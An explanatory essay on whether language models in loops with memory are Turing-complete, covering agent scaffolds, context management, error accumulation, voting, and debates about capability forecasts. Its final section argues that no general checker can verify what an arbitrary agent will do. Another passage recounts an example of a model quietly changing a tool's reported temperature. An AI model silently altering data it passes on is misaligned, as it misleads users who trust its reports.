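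"Without pre-training" is accurate for the network in the middle, but the experiment still involved training, which used the complete rule table. The codes for 249 symbols contain about 16,000 numbers, which gives the training a lot of freedom to satisfy 1,857 rules. The random network does contribute, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time while the correct output depends on two, so the frozen network has to combine them. The experiment shows that a random network can be a usable component when someone designs a code to suit it. Success in every run is encouraging for the conjecture's "almost certainly", but so few runs are compatible with a failure rate of a few per cent, and these networks are far smaller than any commercial language model.

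Lewandowski and colleagues argue that because trained models are universal, a prompt that produces the right behaviour must exist, so researchers should not blame a model's failures at planning or mathematics on inherent computational limits. But this argument would apply equally to a 4-gram table, which nobody expects to plan anything. It also concerns a model that reads a long string two symbols at a time, while the failures occurred in ordinary use.

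Their concept of programmability is more helpful. They define it as how easily users can get a system to do what they want, and argue that this is what training improves. A person can program Llama 4 with written instructions, but the random networks respond only to a code that another network had to learn.

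## What does the result say about agents built around language models?

People also use written instructions to program agents, which are systems in which a language model acts repeatedly on files, websites or other software to carry out a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and tracks the state of the task. Schuurmans' loop fits this definition.

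Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and submit the change for review. Its scaffold supplies notes about the project, documents describing the usual workflow, and fixed formats for calling tools. It also puts the steps in order, checks outputs and handles failures. Most parts of the 2023 loop have a counterpart in such an agent:

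| Schuurmans' loop | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM | a current language model |
| dictionary | notes, files and the repository |
| fifteen stored prompts | standing instructions and workflow documents |
| instruction register `op` | the next prompt, which the scaffold assembles |
| parsers | code that reads the model's tool calls and runs them |
| test for "halt" | a final answer, or a limit on the number of steps |

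### Where the likeness fails

Schuurmans wrote every instruction in advance, so the model only had to determine which one came next. The model in an agent instead generates its program one instruction at a time, so nobody can check the program beforehand. Erik Meijer draws this distinction in *Virtual Machinations*, where he compares an agent's tools to a processor's instruction set but notes that a processor follows an existing program.

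Agents' tools also do far more than Schuurmans' parsers, which he limited to finite-state operations. Many agents can run Python, and Cui and colleagues point out that a system whose context manager can run Python is Turing-complete no matter which transformer it contains. If the model has to start the program itself, it must still produce a correct call, but copying a program from its prompt would be enough.

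Many agents also search their notes by meaning and may retrieve the wrong one, whereas the 2023 dictionary returns exactly the entry that the code looks up. In *Neural Paging*, Chen and Liu (2026) restate the universality result, making explicit its assumptions and the amount of work it requires. If the memory consists of blocks of a fixed size, each step of the Turing machine takes a constant amount of work. But the proof assumes that the system can fetch the block at a given address, which Chen and Liu note is different from approximate semantic search. They also propose a separate controller that learns which blocks to keep in the context window, but they have tested their theory only on synthetic data, not on working agents.

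A model can also alter the data that passes through it. In Meijer's example, a weather tool returns a temperature of 10,000°F and the model reports a more plausible 100°F. He suggests giving the model only variable names and having the scaffold fill in the values. Schuurmans' loop already does this for the position of the head, which the model writes as `%[i]`.

### How the treatment of old text limits a fixed model

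Agents often produce more text than fits in the context window, so the scaffold must decide how to handle the excess. Cui and colleagues prove that this decision determines what a fixed model can compute. They consider only simple context managers, which cannot run general programs.

Some managers have the model write a short summary when the window is nearly full, which replaces the text there and makes room for more input. The system never returns to input it has already summarised, so everything it retains must fit in the window. Since the window has finitely many possible contents, the whole system is a finite automaton and needs only constant space, meaning its memory doesn't grow with the input. It cannot, for example, check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal.

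Another kind of manager works like the one-symbol version of the 2024 Lag system. It appends each new token to the end of the full text and drops the first one. The text's length never changes, so the system can do what a Turing machine can do in linear space, meaning with a tape whose length is at most proportional to the input's. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a window of two tokens is enough to do this.

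If the model can read and write an external memory, as in Schuurmans' loop, the system can compute anything computable. It can add memory entries as needed and return to old ones at any time, so neither the context window nor the length of the input limits its storage.

These limits apply to inputs of unlimited length. The number of states a summarising system can be in grows exponentially with the size of its window, so a system with a large window is unlikely to run out of states in practice. It is more likely to fail because a summary left out something that mattered later. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have a command that summarises old context, but they can also write files, which gives them a read-write memory.

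### A theorem and a test

The agent that Qiao and colleagues define has a memory, two transformers and four simple tools. The memory initially contains the input. In each cycle:

1. The decision transformer reads the memory and produces an output.
2. One tool checks that output for a signal to stop.
3. If there is none, a second tool combines the output with the memory to make a prompt for the execution transformer.
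4. A third tool uses the execution transformer's answer to update the memory.

When the decision transformer signals a stop, the fourth tool extracts the final answer from the memory.

Qiao and colleagues prove that such agents can reproduce any Turing machine. The tools are the same for every machine, and only the two transformers have to be built for the particular one. The tools take time proportional to the length of the text they process. If the machine takes $t$ steps, the agent makes at most $t+1$ decisions. The transformers have to be wider for a machine with more states and symbols, but not for a longer input. One transformer can also play both roles if its prompt indicates which one.

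Applying the theorem to a universal Turing machine gives a single universal agent. However, as in the older proofs, the weights are constructed rather than trained. The decision transformer also reads the whole memory, so its context window must grow with the memory, whereas Schuurmans' model only receives short prompts.

Qiao and colleagues also tested the idea on existing models, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In the single-call condition, a model received the whole expression and could reason in text before answering. In the agent condition, the model used one call to choose which operator to apply next and another to calculate the result, which a tool then wrote back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether an answer was right.

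At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than a single call by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.92% to 83.38%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but its failures to follow the required format or finish within the output limit rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions the agent sometimes did worse than a single call, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

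This experiment is about reliability more than computability. An expression with 30 operators fits easily into a context window, so the single call didn't fail for lack of memory. The experiment shows that splitting a calculation into small steps can help, even when the splitting introduces new errors.

### Why errors accumulate in agents

Errors don't accumulate in the 2023 construction because the same 29 checked prompts recur no matter how long it runs. An agent's prompts contain new file contents, test results and web pages, so nobody has checked most of those prompts.

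If every step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99.99% reliability per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to $s$:

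$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% reliability per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising reliability to 99.99%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, extends this to about 6,930 steps, a hundred times as many.

Errors in real models are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy for the whole task within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

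To find out why, the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had this problem too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Removing the old turns from the prompt also helped. Schuurmans' loop never sends the model its earlier answers, so it has the same protection.

A fresh prompt doesn't help if the mistake is already in the memory. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for small inaccuracies in an agent's notes or files that can build up until they change what it does. A wrong symbol on Schuurmans' tape would be just as harmful, and his proof rules it out only because every write is correct.

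Mistakes can also make the next step harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for a coding agent using GPT-4, an early model, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths and concluded that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have succeeded on about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The average for all ten models fits this conclusion less well, since it fell from 76.3% to 50.5% and the same calculation would predict about 34%.

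Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Toby Ord argued in February 2026 that it falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the usual curves of success against task length cannot settle the question, and that researchers need to run the same tasks repeatedly.

### A million steps without an error

Checking and retrying can keep errors from accumulating over many steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system, using the fairly small model gpt-4.1-mini, correctly made all 1,048,575 moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

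Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model gave the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. It sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other.

If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote with a required lead of $k$ with probability

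$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Suppose the model makes about one error per thousand moves. Without voting, a run of this length would contain about a thousand errors. If the errors in different votes are independent, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move and gives the whole run about a 99.9% chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model failed unusually often on some moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting.

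Like Schuurmans' loop, the design uses short prompts, a stored state and a procedure that a person supplied. For reliability, Schuurmans needed identical outputs for identical prompts, which would make repeated votes useless, whereas Meyerson and colleagues needed some randomness so that a mistake in one vote would not recur in the next.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly when a model performed many steps in one call. In the analysis by Meyerson and colleagues, the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because long answers rarely agree in every detail. Their method also requires someone to divide the task into steps and ensure that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. This is easy for a puzzle with a known solution but much harder for a task such as designing software.

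Agents have nevertheless become much better at long tasks. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of software task a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do this by testing their work and correcting many of their mistakes, without anything like Schuurmans' proof.

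### The debate over relevance

Universality matters most as a reply to claims that language models are limited in principle. Jonathan Marcus (2023), in *LLMs and computation complexity*, argued that they cannot solve computationally hard problems because they do the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem is. Marcus thought this made a catastrophe in the near future less likely. But a Turing machine also does a fixed amount of work per step, and handles harder problems by taking more steps. A model in a loop with a memory can do the same, although the number of steps may be impractically large.

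In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax argues that dangerous AI is at least one major breakthrough away if language models are incapable of general reasoning and neither larger models nor scaffolds can make up for it. Eggsyntax cites proofs about transformers, and later Schuurmans and colleagues' 2024 paper, as evidence that general reasoning is not impossible for these models, but adds that this doesn't mean they learn it in training.

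Experiments influenced eggsyntax's forecasts more than the proofs did. Earlier models had failed badly at puzzles about rearranging blocks, especially when the researchers disguised the wording. When OpenAI's o1-preview did much better in 2024, eggsyntax went from 65% to 80% confident that the current approach, including scaffolds and tools, would lead to original AI research.

Universality doesn't refute sceptics such as the AI researcher François Chollet. In eggsyntax's summary, Chollet holds that language models match new problems against examples from their training and cannot solve truly novel ones. A system that can run every program might still be unable to find the one it needs. Cui and colleagues similarly argue that Turing-completeness concerns whether a function is computable under a particular encoding, not whether a model can learn the solution, generalise it or use it reliably.

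The scaffold can also make this weakness harder to see. A commenter on eggsyntax's post compared heavily scripted agents to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war, which fought well while it could follow a rehearsed plan and much less well after the plan ended. Schuurmans' prompt program is an extreme case, since it specifies every step. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence against a blanket claim that a model in a loop cannot carry out some algorithm, but weak evidence about how soon agents will be able to do research or other unscripted work.

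### What universality implies for safety

Turing's halting theorem applies to any universal system, so no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent with unlimited memory will ever stop. The same is true of many other questions about what an agent will do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether an agent would ever send an email. An agent could simulate any Turing machine and send an email if and only if the machine halts. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

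The theorem rules out a method that works for every agent, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular agent is safe in some respect. It also requires unlimited memory. If the whole system is deterministic, has bounded memory and receives no new outside input, one could in principle settle the question by running it until it halted or repeated a configuration, as with the one-symbol Lag system. This is hopeless in practice for all but the smallest systems, since even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible configurations, a number with 2,467 digits.

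Ordinary software has the same problem, and engineers handle it with limits. A scaffold that allows at most 1,000 model calls, with a time limit on each call and tool, will certainly stop, whichever model it uses. But these limits don't prevent the agent from doing something harmful before it stops.
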